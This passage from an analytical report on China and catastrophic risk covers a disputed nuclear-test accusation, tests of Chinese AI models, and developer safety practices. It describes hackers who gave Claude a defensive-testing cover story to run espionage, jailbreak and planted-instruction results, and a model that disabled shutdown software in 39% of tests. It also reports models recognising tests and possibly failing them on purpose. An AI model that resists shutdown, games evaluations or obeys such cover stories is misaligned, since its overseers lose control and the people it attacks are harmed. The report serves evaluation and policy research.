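Inspections have not ended American suspicion of China. The U.S. State Department reports that in November 2024 the United States told the treaty's members it was concerned about Chinese interest in toxins and drug-based agents. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of an undeclared site, but none has ever done so.

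### The alleged nuclear test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

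Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site. He told diplomats in Geneva that it was a "probable explosion" because its signals resembled past explosions more than earthquakes or mining, AP reports.

Independent experts could not confirm this. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said the network had detected two events twelve seconds apart, both far below the explosive yield of about 500 tons of TNT it is designed to detect. He said the data alone could not establish the cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found features consistent with an explosion but noted that an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one good station records it.

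DiNanno claimed that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang notes that in hard rock this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times weaker, so a 400-ton blast might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The theory explains why the signal was small, but it also makes the accusation harder to disprove, since a weak signal would fit either a hidden test or no test.

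China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, although his energy secretary said this would not involve nuclear explosions. In July 2026 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman repeated that China had honoured its testing moratorium for 30 years (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*). The accusation could be true even if the United States had a motive to exaggerate, and the U.S. State Department had already complained about a lack of transparency in its 2025 report. But in the same report, five years after the alleged test, it reported no new issue with China's moratorium.

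The United States and China share the blame for the lack of an answer. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, and neither country has ratified it. Yeaw also said that China had refused to let seismic stations operate as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, which may offer a way forward. One source told CNN in October 2026 that the Chinese side had first raised the idea and that Washington would consider including test sites (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). A visit six years later might not settle what happened in 2020, but seismic stations near both countries' test sites would make future accusations much easier to check.

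### Anthropic's report of Chinese spying

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged "with high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. The hackers broke the work into harmless-looking steps and told Claude that it was helping with defensive security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

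A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the details and that China opposes hacking and acts against it. The ministry later published its own complaint, a March 2026 item on its website about the use of AI in cyberattacks against China.

Anthropic is a strong source on what its model did, because it had direct access to the accounts and conversations, but a weaker source on who gave the orders. It did not publish its evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, or the technical traces that other security companies could have checked. It also has a commercial and political interest in the subject, because it supports export controls on chips for China. Readers have to take the attribution largely on trust, though it may well be right, since Western governments have blamed Chinese state hackers for many earlier campaigns.

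Unlike the biological and nuclear allegations, this one doesn't involve an alleged treaty violation. Most large states spy, and no agreement bans them from using AI to do it. The case matters for catastrophic risk because it suggests that a government that calls for human control of AI may tolerate handing most of a cyberattack to an AI agent. It also shows that an American company's safeguards failed for a time against a determined user, and such a failure would worry Beijing just as much if the user were a terrorist.

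### How much secrecy proves

In most of these cases China's critics argue that a government with nothing to hide would open its files. A short calculation shows how weak that inference can be. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a violation at 20% before seeing how the government responds to questions. Suppose also that a government in violation would be secretive 90% of the time, and one that had done nothing wrong would be secretive 60% of the time. The chance of a violation, given secrecy, is then:

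(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Of 100 such cases, 20 would involve a violation, and the government would be secretive in 18 of them. It would also be secretive in 48 of the 80 innocent cases. Because secrecy is so common in innocent cases, it raises the estimated probability of a violation by only seven points, from 20% to about 27%.

On the same figures, a government that opened its files would change the estimate more than silence does, lowering it from 20% to about 6%. If China had done nothing wrong, it could therefore gain more from disclosure than it loses from silence.

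The most debatable figure is the 60% chance that an innocent government would be secretive. If that chance were only 20%, the same silence would raise the estimate to 53%. A high figure seems reasonable for China, whose officials hid an epidemic in 2003 that involved neither a weapon nor, as far as anyone knows, a laboratory. Iraq also obstructed inspectors in the 1990s after it had suspended its banned programmes. An analyst also can't repeat the calculation for every new refusal. With the 60% figure, three independent pieces of evidence would raise the estimate to 46%, but three refusals that come from one habit of secrecy are closer to a single piece of evidence.

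A 27% chance of a violation can still justify precautions when the possible harm is a pandemic. It would justify funding better disease surveillance or asking for a visit, but not declaring China guilty.

### Why these cases can't be averaged

These cases are too few to show that China conceals most accidents, and they are famous because something went wrong. A list that included every outbreak China reported on time would show a much better record. For example, when a new bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in 2013, China reported the first three cases to WHO and shared the virus's genetic sequences at once. Foreign scientists praised the response, but hardly anyone cites it today.

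The list could also make China's record look better than it is, because successful concealment leaves no case to study. The world learned about Beijing's SARS patients from one retired surgeon. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat for a deadly anthrax leak from a military site in 1979, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

The cases also involve city officials, the health ministry, military scientists and alleged state hackers, who have different superiors and different reasons to keep quiet. A cover-up in Wuhan is therefore poor evidence about a toxin laboratory run by the armed forces. Both sides keep their evidence on the toxin research and the 2020 explosion secret, so outsiders' judgments of those two cases depend mostly on which government they trust.

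For outbreaks, at least, researchers could measure disclosure more fairly by comparing the time between detection and notification for every serious event in many countries, including those that ended without drawing much attention. WHO holds many of these dates but shares much of the information only with governments.

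## What tests of Chinese AI models show

Open-weight models are among the easiest parts of China's record to check. Foreign analysts need Beijing's permission to read its outbreak records or enter its laboratories, but they can download these models and test them on their own computers, and other researchers can repeat the tests. Tests show fairly well what a model can do on a computer and which requests it refuses. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would help someone cause a catastrophe, especially in biology.

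### How the tests work

| Test | What testers do | What a worrying result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on biology | Set exam-style questions, or ask why an experiment failed | The model has knowledge that few people have | Whether a user could act on the answers |
| Refusal | Send harmful requests, with and without attempts to get round the safeguards, and count the answers | The safeguards are weak | Whether the answers are correct |
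| Simulated cyberattack | Let the model attack flawed software or a practice network | The model can carry out the attack itself | How it would do against a well-defended network |
| Behaviour of agents | Give an agent a task and a chance to break the rules | The model sometimes evades control in a test | How often it would do so in normal use |
| Trial with people | Give some people a model and others only the internet, at random, and compare their work | The model gives people real uplift | What newer models or more skilled people could do |

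Cyber tests most closely resemble the real harm because both the test and the attack take place on a computer. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. These results show that expert advice has become easier to get, but not that a beginner could follow it.

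Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its measured refusal rate is a best case. To find out what those users could do with it, testers have to measure the model's capabilities when it doesn't refuse.

### American tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

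The difference in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in one set of hacking puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The two were closer on graduate-level science questions, where Kimi scored 83.8% and GPT-5 scored 86.9%. Kimi also repeated Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. That result is relevant to concerns about censorship but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

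CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. The table compares both models' scores, taken from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), with the best American score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | Not tested | 57.2 |
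| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 70.5 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 80.1 |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| Mathematics contest (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The Chinese models are far behind on cyber and software tasks but only slightly behind on science questions. Some of the closeness on science comes from the benchmarks, which can't separate strong models well when they all score above 90%.

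The GLM-5.2 evaluation also included a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not grade accuracy, so a wrong answer could count against a model as much as a correct one. The result is therefore evidence about Z.ai's safeguards, not about how much GLM-5.2 would help someone cause biological harm.

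GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the 10 tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a piece of software. It resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had a year earlier, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, while the American models had the filters that ordinary customers face. This is the right comparison for assessing the risk from a criminal who wants to run a model privately. It could be unfair to Z.ai, whose own online service might block more.

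### British tests of cyberattacks

In July 2026, AISI published the most detailed comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a non-expert could do to work that usually requires a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

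AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, so AISI's headline estimate of a lag of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of task. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the frontier, so DeepSeek was probably more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

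UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. These results come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the precise ExploitBench scores, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
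| Browser flaws that led to the most serious kind of attack, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Even the lower rate is worrying, because an attacker can run the model repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, ten would give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a real network would be harder to attack. The simulated one was built with a way in, had no defenders and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team.

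Price also matters if attackers can repeat an attempt. AISI estimates that a full-length run against the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, though repeated attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### What Chinese testers have found

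Chinese groups publish tests of domestic models too. Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in late 2025 that covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in four fields: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It combines these scores into a risk index, which rises as a model becomes more capable and falls as its safeguards improve. A less capable model with no safeguards can therefore get a higher index than a more capable one that refuses nearly every harmful request.

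In the first report, the highest index recorded so far had risen over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the three misuse fields, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Safeguards against biological misuse were poor across the industry. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

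By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. According to its *AI Safety in China*, by August risk indices had risen "severalfold" and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

This is a striking claim from a Chinese organisation. The largest rise in the 2025 report was 50% in a year, but part of the later jump could come from the new version's method rather than from the models. Crossing a threshold on the index also doesn't mean that harm has become likely, because the index combines what a model can do with what it agrees to do. For an open-weight model, the capability score matters more, because users can remove the refusals.

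The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops models itself, reported more reassuring results in 2025. It tested models from several countries against "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", at which a developer should stop. No model crossed a red line. This result is compatible with Concordia AI's later announcement because the two organisations used different thresholds and tested different generations of models.

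Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, focused on how agents behave. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the group ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It is encouraging that one sentence removed most of the behaviour, but an operator has to think to add it.

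Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A research lab had noticed the same trend in Chinese models earlier in the year. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional.

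A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might break the rules because it treats the scenario as a game. The 39% could therefore be too low or too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models can recognise tests. The problem affects tests of behaviour more than tests of knowledge, since recognising a hard exam doesn't help a model pass it, although the model could deliberately fail.

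### The argument for ignoring the lag

In *Red Lines* (June 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, assesses seven Chinese developers and argues for judging risk "in absolute terms", by what their systems can do. CNAS thinks analysts pay too much attention to how far China is behind. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American model could run a better one.

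A model can add to catastrophic risk without being the best in the world, because a terrorist needs only one that is good enough. According to Huxiu, a Chinese news site that carried a translation of the CNAS report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025, so if that level of skill is dangerous, no later rule can withdraw the model.

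Other parts of the CNAS case are weaker. CNAS cites the finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions, but that finding came from a test of a 2025 model, and the GLM-5.2 results published weeks later were much better. CNAS also argues that the most significant risks come from China's political system. That may be true of censorship and espionage, but a criminal in a third country can misuse an open-weight model whatever political system it was developed under.

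The Chinese editors who introduced the translation told readers to approach it critically. They called it a product of adversarial thinking and said that American hawks use such threats to lobby for suppressing Chinese technology. They are right that CNAS wants policy changes, but this doesn't refute the test scores, several of which come from other organisations.

CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, but working that quickly can make an assessment less thorough. The assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks and covered several fields. The assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, covered only cyber, and based its estimate of overall cyber ability on a single benchmark.

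### Who pays the testers

| Tester | Money | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Its task includes assessing "adversary" AI |
| AISI | British government | Works directly with developers and relies on their cooperation |
| Concordia AI | Describes itself as a social enterprise independent of governments | Wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Fangcun AI | Says DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access | Could test only what any customer can reach |
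| CNAS | Foundations, companies (including defence contractors) and governments | Argues for particular policies |
| Epoch AI | Mainly philanthropy | Has also done paid work for OpenAI |

The American case is the most openly political. NIST reports that when CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a minister instead presented AISI as a source of evidence for government and a partner to developers.

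CAISI's technical staff have nevertheless published findings that don't suit Lutnick's message. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI used its own tests and reached the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks. That agreement makes it unlikely that deliberate bias explains the main results.

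The sharpest disagreement is between testers and developers. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests that are not public, so a developer could not have trained on the answers. American companies also choose flattering benchmarks, so outside tests are useful in both countries.

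### How many months behind?

CAISI calculates a lag with a method from school exams, which estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of success. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. To convert this gap into months, CAISI looks at when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

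AISI uses a simpler method, counting the months between an open model's release and that of the earlier closed model that performed about as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months for open models in general, not only Chinese ones. The table applies these lags to a capability that first appeared in a closed American model in June 2026.

| Estimate | Lag | When an open model might match it |
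|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models in general | About 4 months | October 2026 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months | October 2026 |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks | 5 months | November 2026 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on the network attack | Just under 7 months | January 2027 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | About 8 months | February 2027 |

The lag was longer before 2026. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. A lag of that length would move the date to between December 2026 and April 2027.

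These dates are projected from past gaps, so a sudden advance could make them wrong. AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat them. Kimi K3's failure on the hardest browser attacks three months later suggests that some skills take longer to copy than others. CAISI's eight-month figure covers only publicly released models. Including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld, would make the American lead look longer.

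### Why the cyber lag says little about biology

AISI states that its results support no inference about other capabilities, so they don't show that Chinese models are also 4 to 7 months behind in dangerous biology. In CAISI's tests, the gap depends heavily on the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored barely half as much as the best American model on rewriting software, but came within about five points of it on graduate science.

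Models also improve at hacking and biology in different ways. A computer can immediately check whether attack code works, so a developer can train a model on millions of automatically graded attempts. Nobody can grade a laboratory procedure that quickly. But much biological knowledge is in published papers that every developer can use, so a Chinese model could catch up on biological theory sooner than on hacking.

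The Decoder suggests that training on an American model's answers could also explain the uneven gaps. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training would pass on general skills but few cyber skills. If this is right, biology might show a similar gap, since American companies also block dangerous biology questions. However, the explanation is a guess based on the pattern of scores, and chip shortages could account for some of the lag.

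The date on which one model matches another is also a poorer guide to when harm could follow in biology than in hacking. An attacker can use a hacking tool within minutes of downloading it. Someone with a model that can answer virology questions still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, so any harm would come later and might not come at all. But if a 2025 model could already provide enough knowledge for an attack, a lag of any length gives defenders no extra time.

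### What happened when novices entered a laboratory

The best check on the biology scores is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for the practical skills of concern. About half could use chat models and the internet, and the rest only the internet.

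| Result | With chat models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at the task where the models seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the combined estimate was that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

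This result is much less alarming than the exam scores. An exam gives the model a clear question, while a novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention or whether the model's answer is wrong. Reading about a technique also doesn't give the novice practice in doing it.

However, the trial was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. Only nine people completed the main series, four with models and five without. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. Doubling the number of attackers capable of causing a pandemic would be serious even if that number were small.

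The models in the trial are also out of date. On CAISI's overall measure, by April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Two months later, GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The trial is therefore some evidence of how much Chinese open-weight models could help in early 2026, but little evidence about their successors. Anthropic's later study found substantial help on stand-in tasks, which is a reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. No comparable trial of a Chinese model appears to be public.

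CAISI or AISI could run a similar trial with open-weight models to measure uplift, which refusal rates don't measure. Until then, it is reasonable to treat the exam scores as a warning that uplift may be coming, and the existing trial as evidence that in mid-2025 it was modest or absent for beginners. Neither provides much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from expert advice.

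### Biological design models

Chat models are only half of the biological question. Chinese groups also build models that work directly with biological sequences and structures:

- BioMap, a Beijing company, developed xTrimoPGLM with Tsinghua University. It analyses protein sequences and generates new ones.
- Researchers at Alibaba Cloud and Chinese universities built LucaOne, which analyses DNA, RNA and proteins together.
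- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Protenix, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules.

The first of these was very large for its field, with 100 billion parameters. BioMap trained it on about a trillion units of data. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per unit, training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order would have required American developers to report any biological model trained with more than 10²³ operations, a sixth of that amount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it never applied to companies in China.

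None of the three Chinese models appears to have a published safeguard against misuse, such as excluding dangerous viruses from the training data or checking who downloads the model. Most of the world's design tools also lack one. One American exception is Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. That probably reduces the danger, but a determined expert could train the model on such data later, because its weights are public.

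The tests that CAISI and AISI use on chat models would not work well on these biological design tools. A design model takes in a sequence or structure and returns another, so there is no conversation in which it could refuse a malicious request. Testers would have to make its designs in a laboratory to see whether they work, which could be dangerous and, for some designs, illegal. Governments might instead examine the training data and test how well a model performs on harmless proteins or on viruses that infect only bacteria.

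## What Chinese AI developers do about safety

Outside testers usually get a Chinese open-weight model on the day it is released publicly, when it is too late to withdraw it. Any test that could change the release decision has to happen earlier, inside the company or with partners it chooses. By June 2026, none of the three Chinese developers in a leading safety rating had described a test for biological misuse in the report on its main model, and none had published a rule for withholding a dangerous model. Two months later, one of the three, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), nevertheless withheld a model's weights.

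### What the companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table shows six of the nine, with scores out of 4.3.

| Company and model | Biological tests in its report | Cyber tests in its report | Published safety framework | Overall score |
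|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not used to assess risk | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | No | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France), Large 3 | None mentioned | None mentioned | No | 0.33 |
| xAI (US), Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| Anthropic (US), Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |

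The Chinese developers' reports leave out details of safety testing that Anthropic's report includes. For Anthropic, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons, and the company described where the model was useful and where it fell short. Z.ai released the version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations.

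Some earlier Chinese reports contained more. In July 2025 Moonshot, which the institute did not rate, published refusal tests of Kimi K2 that included prompts about chemical and biological weapons. In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek added a safety report to its paper on the model in Nature. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with its filters running, but anyone who downloads R1 can run it without those filters. Both companies mainly tested what their models would refuse, not how much the models could help a user who had removed the refusals.

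Less evidence is available about other companies' safety work. In October 2026, AI Safety in China ran headlines saying that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Both are signs of activity, but a safety department may have no power to stop a release.

### How to read the grades

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades, so the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. The overall score is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. xAI had published biological tests and a framework, yet it scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, partly because reviewers failed it over sexualised images that people made with its Grok model. In risk assessment, xAI received a D− and all three Chinese companies received an F.

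The reviewers rely mostly on public documents and can't check companies' claims, so a company that tests in private looks like one that doesn't test. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Chinese companies also deal with regulators more than with the public, and the institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

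Private filings probably don't close the gap in biology, because the tests for legal registration don't list biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, a draft Shanghai standard lists help with such weapons as a high-risk capability but would require companies to test only for help with cyberattacks. A company could follow every rule and still know little about what its model can do in biology. One reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

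The reviewers credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and having some arrangements for handling incidents. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with properly handling a case in which an agent acted without permission.

American companies' written rules are also less firm than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous, and some now consider what competitors do. Even a weak published rule still helps outsiders, because they can see when a company changes or breaks it.

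### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and got vetted security partners to evaluate it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, and this requirement has no end date.

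A Chinese developer was therefore willing to give up two weeks in a fast-moving market for safety reasons and to say so publicly, which is better evidence of concern for safety than a pledge. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the tests were over, so it probably expected to release the model whatever they showed. It didn't say what test result would have made it keep the weights private. The delay would mainly help defenders who could patch their software in time. There is no equivalent fix for biological threats, because a country can't produce and distribute a vaccine in two weeks.

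### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, whose secretariat is at the state think tank CAICT, organised a domestic pledge. According to China Daily, 17 companies signed it.

| Pledge | Chinese signatories | Main promises | What outsiders can see |
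|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax | Publish a framework by February 2025; set limits on severe risks; do not develop or deploy a model that can't be kept within them | No framework from Z.ai by June 2026 |
| AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Set up safety teams, test models, be open about their limits, study frontier risks | Safety teams at Alibaba and Z.ai; no detailed biological tests for the three main models rated in 2026 |
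| Agent safety, February 2026 | 13 companies | Make AI agents safer | Anonymous test results from CAICT |

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic pledge. DeepSeek gave no public reason, so it may have objected to the pledge, lacked interest, or had some other reason.

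The domestic pledge largely mirrors promises that companies have made abroad, according to the Longterm Wiki. But it lacks the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed a set limit. A company can form a team, run some tests and release the model whatever the team finds, and still keep the Chinese pledge.

CAICT also tests models, so it could check whether companies keep their pledges. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT found in early 2026 that many agents on phones and other devices still failed to refuse unsafe tasks reliably. CAICT did not name the products, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that had signed the agent pledge did better than the rest.

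### The framework from Shanghai

China does have a detailed framework of the kind that Zhipu promised in Seoul, but a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise wrote it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. They used it to test models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, an evaluator considers where the model will run, who or what might cause the harm, and which capability would make it possible. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

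- **Green**, below the yellow line: the developer releases the model normally and keeps monitoring it.
- **Yellow**, between the two lines: the developer adds safeguards and controls who can use the model and how.
- **Red**, above the red line: the developer suspends development, deployment or both.

The laboratory's 2025 tests put no model in the red zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in it for biology and chemistry. The biology and chemistry result is awkward for China's open-weight developers because, if they followed the framework, they would have to keep a yellow-zone model's weights private, at least until they had safeguards that users could not remove.

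The laboratory has applied the framework in its own research, but no major Chinese company appears to have adopted it publicly. Adoption would hurt a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot much more than it hurts a research laboratory, because free weights are central to how such companies compete.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and describes the organisation more accurately.

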